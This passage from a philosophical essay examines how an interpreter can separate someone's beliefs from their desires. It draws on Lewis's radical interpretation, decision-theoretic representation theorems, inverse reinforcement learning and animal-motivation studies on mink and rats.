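The other side of the dilemma assumes uniqueness, the view that a person's total evidence justifies exactly one set of beliefs. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that Karl then turns out to be far too rational:

1. Karl's evidence justifies exactly one set of beliefs.
2. If we attribute those beliefs to him, he is perfectly rational in what he believes.
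3. Whatever Karl does, there is some set of desires that would make his actions perfectly rational, given those beliefs.
4. If we attribute those desires to him as well, he is perfectly rational in everything.
5. The correct interpretation is supposed to be the most rational one. So Karl really is perfectly rational, which is absurd.

Suppose Karl has lost his keys and looks in the same empty drawer three times in two minutes. After the first look, his evidence shows that the keys aren't there, so we must say he believes they aren't. To make sense of the second and third looks, we must then say he likes opening drawers. The obvious explanation is that he wants his keys and is too flustered to search sensibly, but that explanation makes him less rational.

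Buchanan and Dogramaci set aside cases involving morality or pain, where Williams and Pautz would object to the third premise. In other cases, they say, a follower of Lewis has to hold that a great many desires are irrational whatever a person believes, because if only a few are, Karl will still count as almost perfectly rational. The usual example of such a desire is the desire for Anscombe's saucer of mud, and Williams himself is undecided about it.

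A simpler reason to reject the interpretation that Karl likes opening drawers is that hardly anyone does, whereas nearly everyone who has lost something has looked in the same place twice. We don't have to decide whether liking to open drawers would be irrational, because we know it would be unusual. But this is a fact about people that we learned by living with them.

### Whether experience can support a desire

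Buchanan and Dogramaci say that Karl's evidence doesn't constrain his desires at all. Pautz's example of pain seems to show that it can. They reply that many philosophers would say a pain that one has no desire to avoid is impossible, not irrational. Even if Pautz is right, they add, it might be rational for people to mind the same pain to different degrees. Some creatures may never feel pain, and we need to explain their desires too. And a desire to avoid pain has nothing to do with what Karl thinks about emeralds. They make this last point about Williams's moral demands as well.

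These are good replies if pain is the only experience that gives us reasons to want things. But Pautz suggests that pleasures, tastes and other feelings may do too. If Karl is delighted to see a green emerald and indifferent to a blue one, he seems to have a reason to want the green one. This would not imply that everybody ought to want green emeralds, because other people might feel differently about them.

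Williams (2023), in *Affect, Desire and Interpretation*, has since added feelings of pleasure and displeasure to the facts that determine what someone desires, to explain how one person can want something more than another person does. He imagines two men, Bob and Bob\*, who always make the same choices. Bob dislikes nearly everything and goes running because it is the least bad option, while Bob\* enjoys nearly everything and likes running best. Running might be worth −2 to Bob and television −5, while they are worth 8 and 5 to Bob\*. Adding 10 to every utility never changes which option ranks highest, so we could not discover from their choices that Bob\* wants to run more than Bob does. Williams explains this difference in desire by the difference in their feelings.

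Feelings could fill a gap in Lewis's scheme by giving Karl reasons for his desires, as evidence gives him reasons for his beliefs. But if Karl's reasons depend on how things feel to him, we would have to find out what he enjoys, and could no longer tell what he has reason to want by consulting our own values.

This may also limit which agents we can interpret. Pautz describes a robot that functions just like Karl but has no conscious experiences. He thinks many interpretations of its beliefs and desires would be equally good, and none would stand out as correct. If he is right, we could not use our own values to determine what the robot wants, even if doing so worked well for Karl.

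### Elliott's defense of Lewis

Elliott argues that Buchanan and Dogramaci have attacked a view that Lewis did not hold. Lewis sometimes said that the right attitudes are those that would best rationalize what a person does, but he never said that they make her as rational as possible. He thought that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory ordinary people use to understand one another. According to folk psychology, people have "a modicum of rationality" but can still make plenty of mistakes. An interpreter who followed it could make sense of a flustered man who looks in the same drawer three times.

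Elliott also thinks that Lewis gave a fairly small role to the interpreter's view of what is reasonable. Fit comes first, and humanity mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott compares this to measuring temperature. The numbers must reflect which things are hotter than others, but we are free to choose a zero and a unit. Lewis also did not rely on representation theorems, which derive credences and utilities from preferences alone.

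Lewis also came to think he had been wrong to consider Karl apart from other people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, the same state no longer has its usual causes and effects. We would still say the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of this model. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that usually plays the role of a desire for fame in human beings, even if nothing he does would lead us to attribute the desire to him.

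This suggests another answer to the case of the two Karls. Even if they would always behave alike, they could be in different inner states. If the bold Karl is in a state that works as a confident belief in most people, and the cautious Karl is not, then their beliefs differ.

Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind of creature Karl should count as. If human brains turned out to differ enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. We would then have no typical members of the kind to compare him with.

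### Whose values

According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek complained in 2007 that Lewis had not said how to measure a person's overall rationality. Anyone whose theory relies on "our" values also has to say who "we" are. Suppose a monk and a gourmet both watch Karl have bread and water for supper. The monk thinks Karl wants a simple life, and the gourmet thinks Karl can't afford anything better. If each could use his own values as the standard, what Karl wanted would depend on who was watching him. That can't be right if the theory is supposed to explain what makes it true that Karl wants something.

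Lewis could answer that his principles belong to a common-sense theory of persons, which he called "common property." The monk and the gourmet both know that some people choose plain food and that others can afford nothing else, so either could check how much money Karl has. Williams can answer that Karl's actual reasons are what matter, whatever anyone thinks they are. An interpreter would still have to use her own judgment about those reasons, but if she judged badly, she would be wrong about Karl.

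Pautz argues that Lewis's own position is circular. Lewis relied on values to exclude strange interpretations of Karl's desires. But in 1989 he defined values in terms of what Karl and his community would desire to desire, so we would need to know what these people desire before we could use their values to find out.

Elliott takes the values in Lewis's refined principle to be those that humans share, and thinks Lewis would doubtless have allowed that Martians might have different ones. Suppose a Martian gives away its food every evening and is hungry by morning. An interpreter with human values might think that it is generous or that it expects something in return, but it may like being hungry. She could find out by watching what it does when nobody is there to take the food, but only if she had begun to doubt that it shared her values.

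### A norm or a fact about human beings

Lewis said that the common-sense theory of persons is partly definitional and partly empirical. By definition, nothing counts as someone's beliefs and desires unless it roughly conforms to the theory's principles. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has a set of beliefs and desires that conforms to them.

The rule against interpreting Karl as cruel has to be definitional if it is justified at all. Nobody could learn from experience that people who send money to distant villages are usually kind if a cruel interpretation would fit everything they ever did. The interpreter has to prefer the kind interpretation before she considers the evidence.

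Most of our assumptions about other people's basic desires are based on what people usually want. We expect Karl to like company and dislike raw eel, and we can find out we were wrong. If it turned out that most people love raw eel, we would start to expect strangers to love it, without first deciding whether they *ought* to.

What people ought to want can also differ from what they do want. Suppose an interpreter is convinced that parents ought to care as much about strangers' children as about their own, and she sees a father run into a burning school. If she attributed to him the desires she thinks he ought to have, she would expect him to rescue whichever child he reached first, but he is more likely to look for his daughter. She might predict this by imagining what she would do, since she probably doesn't live up to her own principle. Even if she had no children, she could predict it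 from having noticed how parents behave.

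## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from desires

If our opinions about what people ought to want can mislead us, we could try watching what people do instead. Someone who walks past a sandwich stall every day to buy eel presumably likes eel. Economists who use the theory of revealed preference generalize this method by assuming that people choose rationally and inferring their preferences from their choices.

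We can test the method on the courier robot, which has a short route that succeeds only if a bridge is open and a long route that succeeds with probability 0.6. The company told us earlier that the robot only wants to deliver its parcel. Suppose instead nobody has told us anything, and we see the robot take the short route.

The robot might have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and want only to deliver the parcel. If a delivery is worth 1, the short route is worth 0.7 and the long route 0.6. But the robot might have a credence of 0.3 and an extra liking for the short route, perhaps because its makers also wanted it to save battery power. It would still choose the short route if that liking were worth more than 0.3. If the liking is worth 0.4, the short route is worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, as before.

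When we knew the robot's goal, we could measure its credence by varying the long route's chance of success. We can't do this when we don't know its goal. A robot with a credence of 0.7 and no special liking will switch to the long route when that route's chance of success passes 0.7, and so will a robot with a credence of 0.3 and a liking worth 0.4.

New evidence can tell the two robots apart in this case. Suppose a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time reads "closed." The credence of the robot that only wants to deliver should fall from 0.7 to about 0.37, and that of the robot that likes the short route should fall from 0.3 to about 0.10. The short route is now worth 0.37 to the first robot and 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 to the second. If the long route has a 0.45 chance of success, the first robot will take the long route and the second will take the short one, provided that both trust the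 sensor equally.

### Trading probability against utility

A more thorough disguise changes how much the agent cares about what happens in each state. A state, in decision theory, is a way the world might be that the agent does not choose, such as the bridge being open. Multiply the probability of each state by some positive factor, choosing the factors so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Then divide every utility in that state by the same factor. The factors cancel:

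Σ [P(s) × k(s)] × [U(A, s) / k(s)] = Σ P(s) × U(A, s)

Here s is a state, k(s) is its factor, and U(A, s) is the utility of act A in that state. Every act keeps its expected utility, so the agent's choices stay the same.

For example, a street vendor has to decide whether to stock umbrellas or ice cream. Here are two interpretations of her:

| Interpretation | State | Credence | Utility of umbrellas | Utility of ice cream |
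|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about the weather | Rain | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Undecided about the weather | Sun | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Expects rain | Rain | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Expects rain | Sun | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |

We get from the first interpretation to the second by multiplying her utilities for rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and her utilities for sun by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Umbrellas have an expected utility of 6 and ice cream 4 on both interpretations, so she will stock umbrellas on either one. On the second, she expects rain, and what she earns in sunshine matters four times as much to her, relative to what she earns in rain, as it does on the first. That would not be very strange, since the café where she likes to spend her money may open only in good weather.

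Offering her a bet would not reveal her credences. If she can choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it is sunny, she will be indifferent on both interpretations, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. A weather forecast would not help either. When she conditionalizes on the forecast, she multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the forecast was in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The factors still cancel, and the rescaling affects every act equally. So the vendor's choices still fit both interpretations, even though she, unlike the kind and cruel Karls, sees how things turn out every day.

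Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) reports that the literature treats it as solvable only when the agent can influence which state comes about. The courier example shows how this might work. Suppose the courier either has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and values every delivery at 1, or has a credence of 0.3 and values a delivery at 7/3 when the bridge is open and 3/7 when it is closed. Both interpretations fit the same choices of route. Now suppose the courier has two more options. It can phone the harbor office, which will open the bridge half the time and close it otherwise, and then take the short route. Or it can hand the parcel to a drone that always succeeds. The drone is worth 1 on both interpretations. Phoning is worth 0.5 on the first and 0.5 × 7/3, or about 1.17, on the second. So we should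 be able to tell which interpretation is right from whether the courier phones or uses the drone.

However, this requires knowing how well the courier expects the phone call to work, which is another of its beliefs. Baccelli argues that the problem can be solved even for agents with no influence over the state. In separate work on whether bets reveal beliefs, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. An interpreter who uses these is no longer inferring beliefs and desires from the agent's behavior alone.

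### What a representation theorem proves

Some well-known results, called representation theorems, seem to show that this problem can't arise. Such a theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function and one utility function will reproduce them by the rule of maximizing expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. One typical condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Frank Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the most famous one in 1954.

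In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. To get a unique probability function, he assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Under this assumption, if the vendor would rather have a prize if it rains than the same prize if it is sunny, we can conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. With enough comparisons of this kind, we can work out numerical probabilities.

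The assumption matters because it is not always obvious what counts as the same prize. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting a dollar if the rate is 100 and getting a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate, her credence in each rate is 0.5. She is also indifferent between getting 100 yen at the lower rate and 200 yen at the higher one. If a yen is worth the same to her at either rate, and 200 yen are worth twice as much as 100, her credence in the lower rate must be 2/3. Her choices are consistent with either credence, so an interpreter has to decide which currency has a constant value before working out what she believes.

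Savage's theorem shows that exactly one interpretation fits the agent's preferences among those on which utilities do not depend on the state. The vendor's preferences can meet all of Savage's conditions and still fit the interpretation on which she expects rain. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that there are infinitely many such alternative interpretations, and infinitely many more if the representation may also vary with the act.

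### Jeffrey's theory and comparative belief

In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that replaces Savage's imaginary acts with preferences between propositions. An agent who prefers X to Y would, roughly, rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. A proposition that is bound to be true is no news, and has a utility of 0.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that preferences in this theory fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. We can replace the original functions with:

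P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × U(X))

U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + c × U(X))

The product P(X) × U(X) stays the same, and so does the order of the utilities. Suppose Karla has a credence of 0.4 that her career will succeed, which would be worth 3 to her, and 0.6 that it will fail, which would be worth −2. If c is 0.25, her credence in success becomes 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, and its utility falls to about 1.71. Her credence in failure becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and its utility falls to −4. So we can't tell from her choices which outcome she thinks more likely, and she may be a pessimist who would be delighted to succeed or an optimist who would be devastated to fail.

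This transformation works only if everything Karla can imagine has a utility above −4. Anything worse would make 1 + c × U(X) negative, and a probability can't be negative. If her utilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, and her preferences would determine her credences. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unbounded, and find it hard to see why anyone should need unbounded desires to have beliefs.

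They say that Jeffrey's theory can't settle whether Karla believes more strongly that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. This seems too sweeping. If she doesn't care where it snows, both propositions have the same utility, so the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same number and cannot reverse their order. The comparison is unsettled only if she would prefer one piece of news to the other.

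### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's target is an argument they associate with Lewis and Davidson. An interpreter who knew all the physical facts about Karla could supposedly work out her preferences from her behavior, then use a representation theorem to deduce what she believes and wants. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of these faults:

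- Underdetermination: Karla's preferences fit several conflicting accounts of what she believes.
- Inapplicability: the theorem requires preferences that no actual person comes close to having.
- Inaccessibility: the theorem requires information that the physical facts would not give the interpreter.

In Jeffrey's theory, preferences underdetermine beliefs and desires. Savage avoids this by requiring preferences over every possible function from states to consequences, including constant acts, which have the same consequence whatever happens. But suppose Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity. She would need preferences about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite hits or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. A newer version of Savage's theorem needs only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even these would be impossible.

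Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, is less worried about constant acts. If someone cared about only two or three things, then for each of them there might well be an act that guaranteed it in every relevant state. Most people care about far more, so the objection to constant acts still applies to them.

Other repairs to Jeffrey's theory lead to inaccessibility. James Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by how strongly Karla believes them. The ranking selects one probability function, but the interpreter was supposed to discover that ranking, and Joyce does not think it can be derived from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef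 with beer, but no choice of dinner would reveal which *conditional* she prefers.

The trilemma is a serious problem for anyone who relies on these theorems alone, but Lewis also used the principle of charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't use charity until she knows what evidence Karla has and how Karla was already disposed to respond to it. But Lewis meant the interpreter to use charity to infer those dispositions, by assuming that Karla learns from evidence much as we do. So the reply shows only that his method depends on more than choices, not that it fails.

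Elliott adds that choices may not reveal even preferences. Suppose Karl has 100 options this evening and goes out for Thai food. We learn that he likes this option best, but not how he ranks the other 99, which include dancing like a chicken and singing a Springsteen ballad. We could ask which of those two he would choose if he could do nothing else. But then he would have to *believe* that he could do nothing else, and would probably have to revise many of his beliefs about how the world works. His choice would reveal what he preferred in that situation, which might not be what he prefers now. Asking what he would choose works better when the change is small. If the Thai restaurant is closed, we can safely infer from his next choice whether he prefers Italian food to Indian.

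### Fitting a representation without being like it

Even a unique representation might not describe the agent. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) points out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. The paper also describes a case in which Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he values endangering her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would assign him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences.

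Someone might object that this story is impossible, since a state that never led Holmes to endanger anyone would not be a desire to endanger people. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection assumes a necessary connection between desires and preferences that the theorem does not prove. They then ask whether this assumption is empirical.

If expected utility theory is meant to describe how people actually choose, the evidence counts against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. This is hard to explain if they are maximizing expected utility, because the drive and the saving are the same in both cases. We could say they get a special thrill from a large percentage discount, but if we adjust people's utilities whenever they seem to make a mistake, "utility" will include every habit and bias that we normally think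 keeps them from getting what they want.

Alternatively, we could define someone's beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem assigns. The assumption would then be true by definition. But most people's preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions, so most people would have no beliefs or desires in this sense. For anyone who did, we would still need a reason to think that these were beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

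Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the form of the beliefs is also open. Preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg give an example:

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

This turns a credence of 0.5 into 0, 0.75 into 2 and 0.9 into 8. The vendor's credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in sun add up to 1, as probabilities should, but the new numbers add up to 0. An agent could store its beliefs in this form and choose exactly as before, as long as its decision rule first converted them back into probabilities.

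Unlike Fahrenheit and Celsius, these two scales for belief disagree about which differences are larger. Zynda suggests that we could take only the order of someone's degrees of belief to be real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then say that Karla thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it *much* more likely. Yet such differences seem to explain, for example, why she has to think longer about some bets than others. *Realism and representations in decision theory* develops Zynda's example to work out when two representations are only different ways of saying the same thing. The two interpretations of the vendor clearly differ in more than wording, because she either expects rain or doesn't.

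### Inferring rewards from good choices

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's reward function from the agent's behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation, and a rational agent aims for the highest total. Researchers usually simplify the problem by assuming the agent knows how its environment works, so that only its desires are unknown.

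The reward function can still be unclear for two reasons, which Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). One is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent should do. This is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. The other is that we may have seen the agent in too few environments. If the courier's parcel is always addressed to the far side of the river, we can't tell whether the courier wants to deliver parcels or to cross the river, but we can find out by giving it a parcel for the near side. Amin and Singh showed that we can remove this kind of doubt by observing an agent's optimal behavior across a class of environments that includes every way its actions might lead to results.

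Richens and colleagues had to know an agent's goals to recover its beliefs. Here we have to know its beliefs to recover its goals.

Real agents also make mistakes. A common way to allow for this is to assume noisy rationality, on which an agent is more likely to choose an act the better it is, but sometimes chooses a worse one. Specifically, the probability of each act is proportional to the exponential of its value. For the courier, this gives:

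ln [P(short) / P(long)] = U × p + x − U × q

Here U is the value of a delivery, p is the courier's credence that the bridge is open, x is any extra liking for the short route, and q is the long route's chance of success. Suppose the courier takes the short route 73 percent of the time when q is 0.6, and 50 percent of the time when q is 0.7. The left side is then 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so U must be 10. We can therefore infer from the courier's mistakes how strongly it wants to deliver, which we could not learn from perfectly consistent choices. But we still can't tell what it believes about the bridge, because the figures fit both a credence of 0.7 with no extra liking and a credence of 0.3 with an extra liking of 4.

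### Agents that make systematic mistakes

Human mistakes are often systematic, so noisy rationality also describes many of them poorly. Smith, who is allergic to chocolate, may buy it every time he reaches the checkout. If we assumed that his mistakes were random, we would have to conclude that he prefers chocolate and hives to neither. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't solve this by inferring his way of planning and his reward function together, because his behavior can't determine both.

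They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p, the "planner," is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a choice for every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Even if we knew what Smith would do in every possible situation, every reward function would belong to some pair that fits, because some planner turns it into π.

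In particular, these three odd interpretations of Smith would all fit:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces the same behavior whatever he wants.
- In every situation he wants to do exactly what he does, and he always chooses the most immediately rewarding act.
- In every situation he wants to do anything except what he does, and he always chooses the least rewarding act.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. We can also reverse any interpretation that seems sensible. Perhaps Smith loves chocolate, hates hives and gives in to temptation. The reversed Smith hates chocolate and longs for hives, but his planner reverses these desires and then applies the same weakness for temptation, so he buys the chocolate too.

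The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. From any pair that fits, we can recover Smith's policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
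2. We can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few extra lines of code. "He wants to do whatever he does" needs only the policy and a rule that gives a reward of 1 for following it.
3. So the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed Smith is about as simple as the sensible one.

The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which of Smith's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant high number will often pay more for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper would have to include how much this distorts each purchase. Nobody has defined "sensible" exactly, so Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the sensible pair is more complex as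 a conjecture supported by examples. They also acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which "0" meant the correct account of Smith, but only if they already knew that account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help pick out the sensible pair either.

All these interpretations predict the same behavior, so any of them will do if we only want to know what Smith will buy, but the differences matter if we want to help him. A shop assistant who thought Smith was giving in to temptation might move the chocolate away from the checkout, while one who thought Smith wanted hives might offer him a second bar. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if any reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the greatest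 possible loss.

An odd interpretation can be right. The robot that looked up its choice between a bell and a horn in a table may well have wanted nothing, and would have behaved the same way whatever its makers wanted. We know this from how it works inside.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate the value of looking inside an agent. Alice has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Both stories explain her call, but they give her opposite desires and opposite estimates of who will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's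 behavior, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But we would have to be sure that a variable labeled "chance of winning" represented the chance of winning. Finding the corresponding states in a human brain is harder still.

### Which further assumptions are normative

An interpreter who knows only an agent's choices therefore needs a further assumption, and some candidates concern what the agent *ought* to believe or want. Transitivity is one, but it does not separate the two interpretations of the vendor, because both are coherent.

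Savage's assumption about utilities would separate beliefs from desires, but it is not a plausible norm, because there is nothing irrational about caring more for money on days when the café is open. It also does not seem that Karla ought to have unbounded desires, and some, including Joyce, think such desires would be irrational. An interpreter can still adopt either assumption to simplify the calculations, or as a guess about a particular person.

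Noisy rationality is likewise a claim about how people do choose, not about what they ought to want, even though it is hard to test by observing choices. We can't tell how often Smith makes mistakes unless we know what he wants.

Lewis's principle of charity is openly normative, and Elliott agrees that we need some such limit on what people can believe and want. The principle would rule out interpreting Smith as longing for hives, at least if nothing in his life made that desire reasonable. But it may not rule out either interpretation of the vendor, because she could be reasonable whether she expects rain or is undecided about it, and whether or not she cares more about money in good weather.

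Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumption" more broadly, for any assumption about a person's rewards or planning that we can't deduce from observations. They compare their result to Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is." The comparison is a little misleading, because what Smith wants is a fact about Smith, even if his behavior doesn't reveal it. "Most people dislike hives" would count as normative in their sense if we had to assume it before interpreting anyone's behavior, but it is a claim about what people actually want. "Smith makes a mistake when he gives in to temptation," however, involves a standard of good planning.

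People disagree about such standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle. The answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side. Still, we usually agree about simpler cases such as Smith's. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. That follows if people can observe only behavior. But most of us have also wanted something, given in, and regretted it, and we did not have to infer the desire from our own behavior. When we suppose Smith is like us, we may be wrong about him, but we are not relying on a view about what he ought to want.

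## Evidence for basic desires, and the norms it still relies on

Choices alone show only which option an agent picked, but an interpreter can often observe more. She can make an option harder to get and see whether the agent still pursues it. She can also change the agent's beliefs, and sometimes examine its brain. To learn whether Brown wants to see the desert for its own sake, she could tell him that his spider also lives near his home and see whether he still goes. This test doesn't require a view about what anyone ought to collect.

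### How much an animal will pay

An animal that visits one compartment more often than another shows which it prefers, but not how much either matters to it. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* describes the usual solution, which is to make the animal work for access. Researchers might add weight to a door until the animal gives up, then compare the result with the weight it will move to reach food.

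Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method on 16 farm-raised mink. Wild mink dive and swim for prey, but fur farms keep mink in wire cages. Each mink had an ordinary farm cage that led to seven other compartments. One gave access to a shallow pool, others held a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, or new objects such as traffic cones, and the seventh was empty. The experimenters put weights on the doors, ranging from nothing to 1.25 kilograms, and kept each weight on for a week.

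The pool came first on every measure, including the most weight the mink would push to reach it and how little their visits fell as the weight increased. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, they pushed 17 percent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach their second choice. The researchers also shut the mink out of some compartments for a day and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. A draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, reports that cortisol rose by 34 percent when the mink lost the pool and by 50 percent when they lost their food. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment.

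The mink worked to reach a pool of water even though they came from a stock that farmers had bred in captivity for over 70 generations. Defenders of fur farming had argued that mink must have adapted to cages because they are healthy and breed well in them. Someone who derived desires from biological needs might have agreed, since a caged mink can survive and reproduce without a pool.

*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, defines a "behavioural need" partly by motivation. Under this definition, an animal needs to do something if its welfare suffers when it cannot satisfy its motivation to do it. Dennett's rule derives desires from needs, but anyone who uses this definition has to discover the desire before they can establish the need.

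The experiment also gives some evidence that the desire was basic. The mink always had food in their cages, except when the researchers were testing the effects of removing it. If they wanted the pool only as a place to catch prey, they should have lost interest over the six weeks. But they may just have been slow to learn that there was nothing to catch. *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* raises the same question about hungry chickens, which walked through water, something hens dislike, to forage in wood shavings that contained no food. They may enjoy foraging itself, or they may still have hoped to find food.

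How hard an animal works for something can also mislead us about how much it wants it. Researchers often make chickens peck a key for food, but hungry chickens peck more anyway, so the extra pecks may not be much of a burden. The apparatus may also strengthen a desire. *Is out of sight out of mind?* tested six mink with and without cues such as the sight of each resource at the point where the mink had to choose. The cues affected four of the five measures of motivation, but not the greatest effort the mink would make to reach a resource.

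Even a perfect measure of how hard mink will work for something would still depend on the assumption that they work harder for what they want more. A mink that simply enjoyed pushing doors would be an exception, but it would have pushed just as hard to enter the empty compartment. A mink that works hardest for whatever it least wants is harder to rule out. The cortisol measurements help somewhat, because such a mink should have been calmer when the pool was shut. But cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool tended to be those that became most active.

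### Wanting without liking

Finding out what an animal enjoys may not tell us what it wants. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review experiments in which the two differ. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. By putting sugar water directly into a rat's mouth, experimenters can see whether it likes the taste even if it would never have gone to get it.

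In some of these experiments, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in targeted parts of rats' brains. Afterwards, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as much as ever when they tasted something sweet. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more.

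People can also pursue something without knowing it. In another study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An interpreter who relied on their reports would have missed this.

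Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, reported a stranger case. They altered neurons in rats' brains so that laser light would activate them, and turned on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimeters of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, soon learned to keep away, and received an average of 1.75 shocks per session. In two of the groups whose neurons did respond, the rats averaged about 14. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and they still flinched when they touched it. When the researchers left the laser off for a day, these rats mostly avoided the rod, but they returned to it once the researchers started using the laser again.

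It is not obvious what these rats wanted. If they had wanted the laser, they could have turned it on by hovering near the rod without touching it, but none of them did. This argument assumes that a rat will take the least painful way to its goal and that these rats had noticed that hovering was enough. A dummy rod that turned on the laser but gave no shocks attracted them no more than it attracted the control rats, and this result does not depend on what they had noticed about hovering. Nguyen and Berridge think it more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod than that they wanted the shocks.

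Not everyone agrees that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which the same goal explains both an animal's efforts to get a reward and its emotion when it succeeds. The article describes "wanting" in Berridge's sense as a conditioned tendency to approach rewards. If that is right, the pull of the rod might not be a desire.

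### Desire as a state of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder bases a theory of desire on this part of neuroscience. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, gives the version that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. In this version, to have a basic desire for something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Arpaly and Schroeder regard neither motivation nor pleasure as essential to desire, according to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

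The theory deals well with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire were just a disposition to act, Radioman would want radios to be on, which seems wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that his disposition is not enough to give him this desire.

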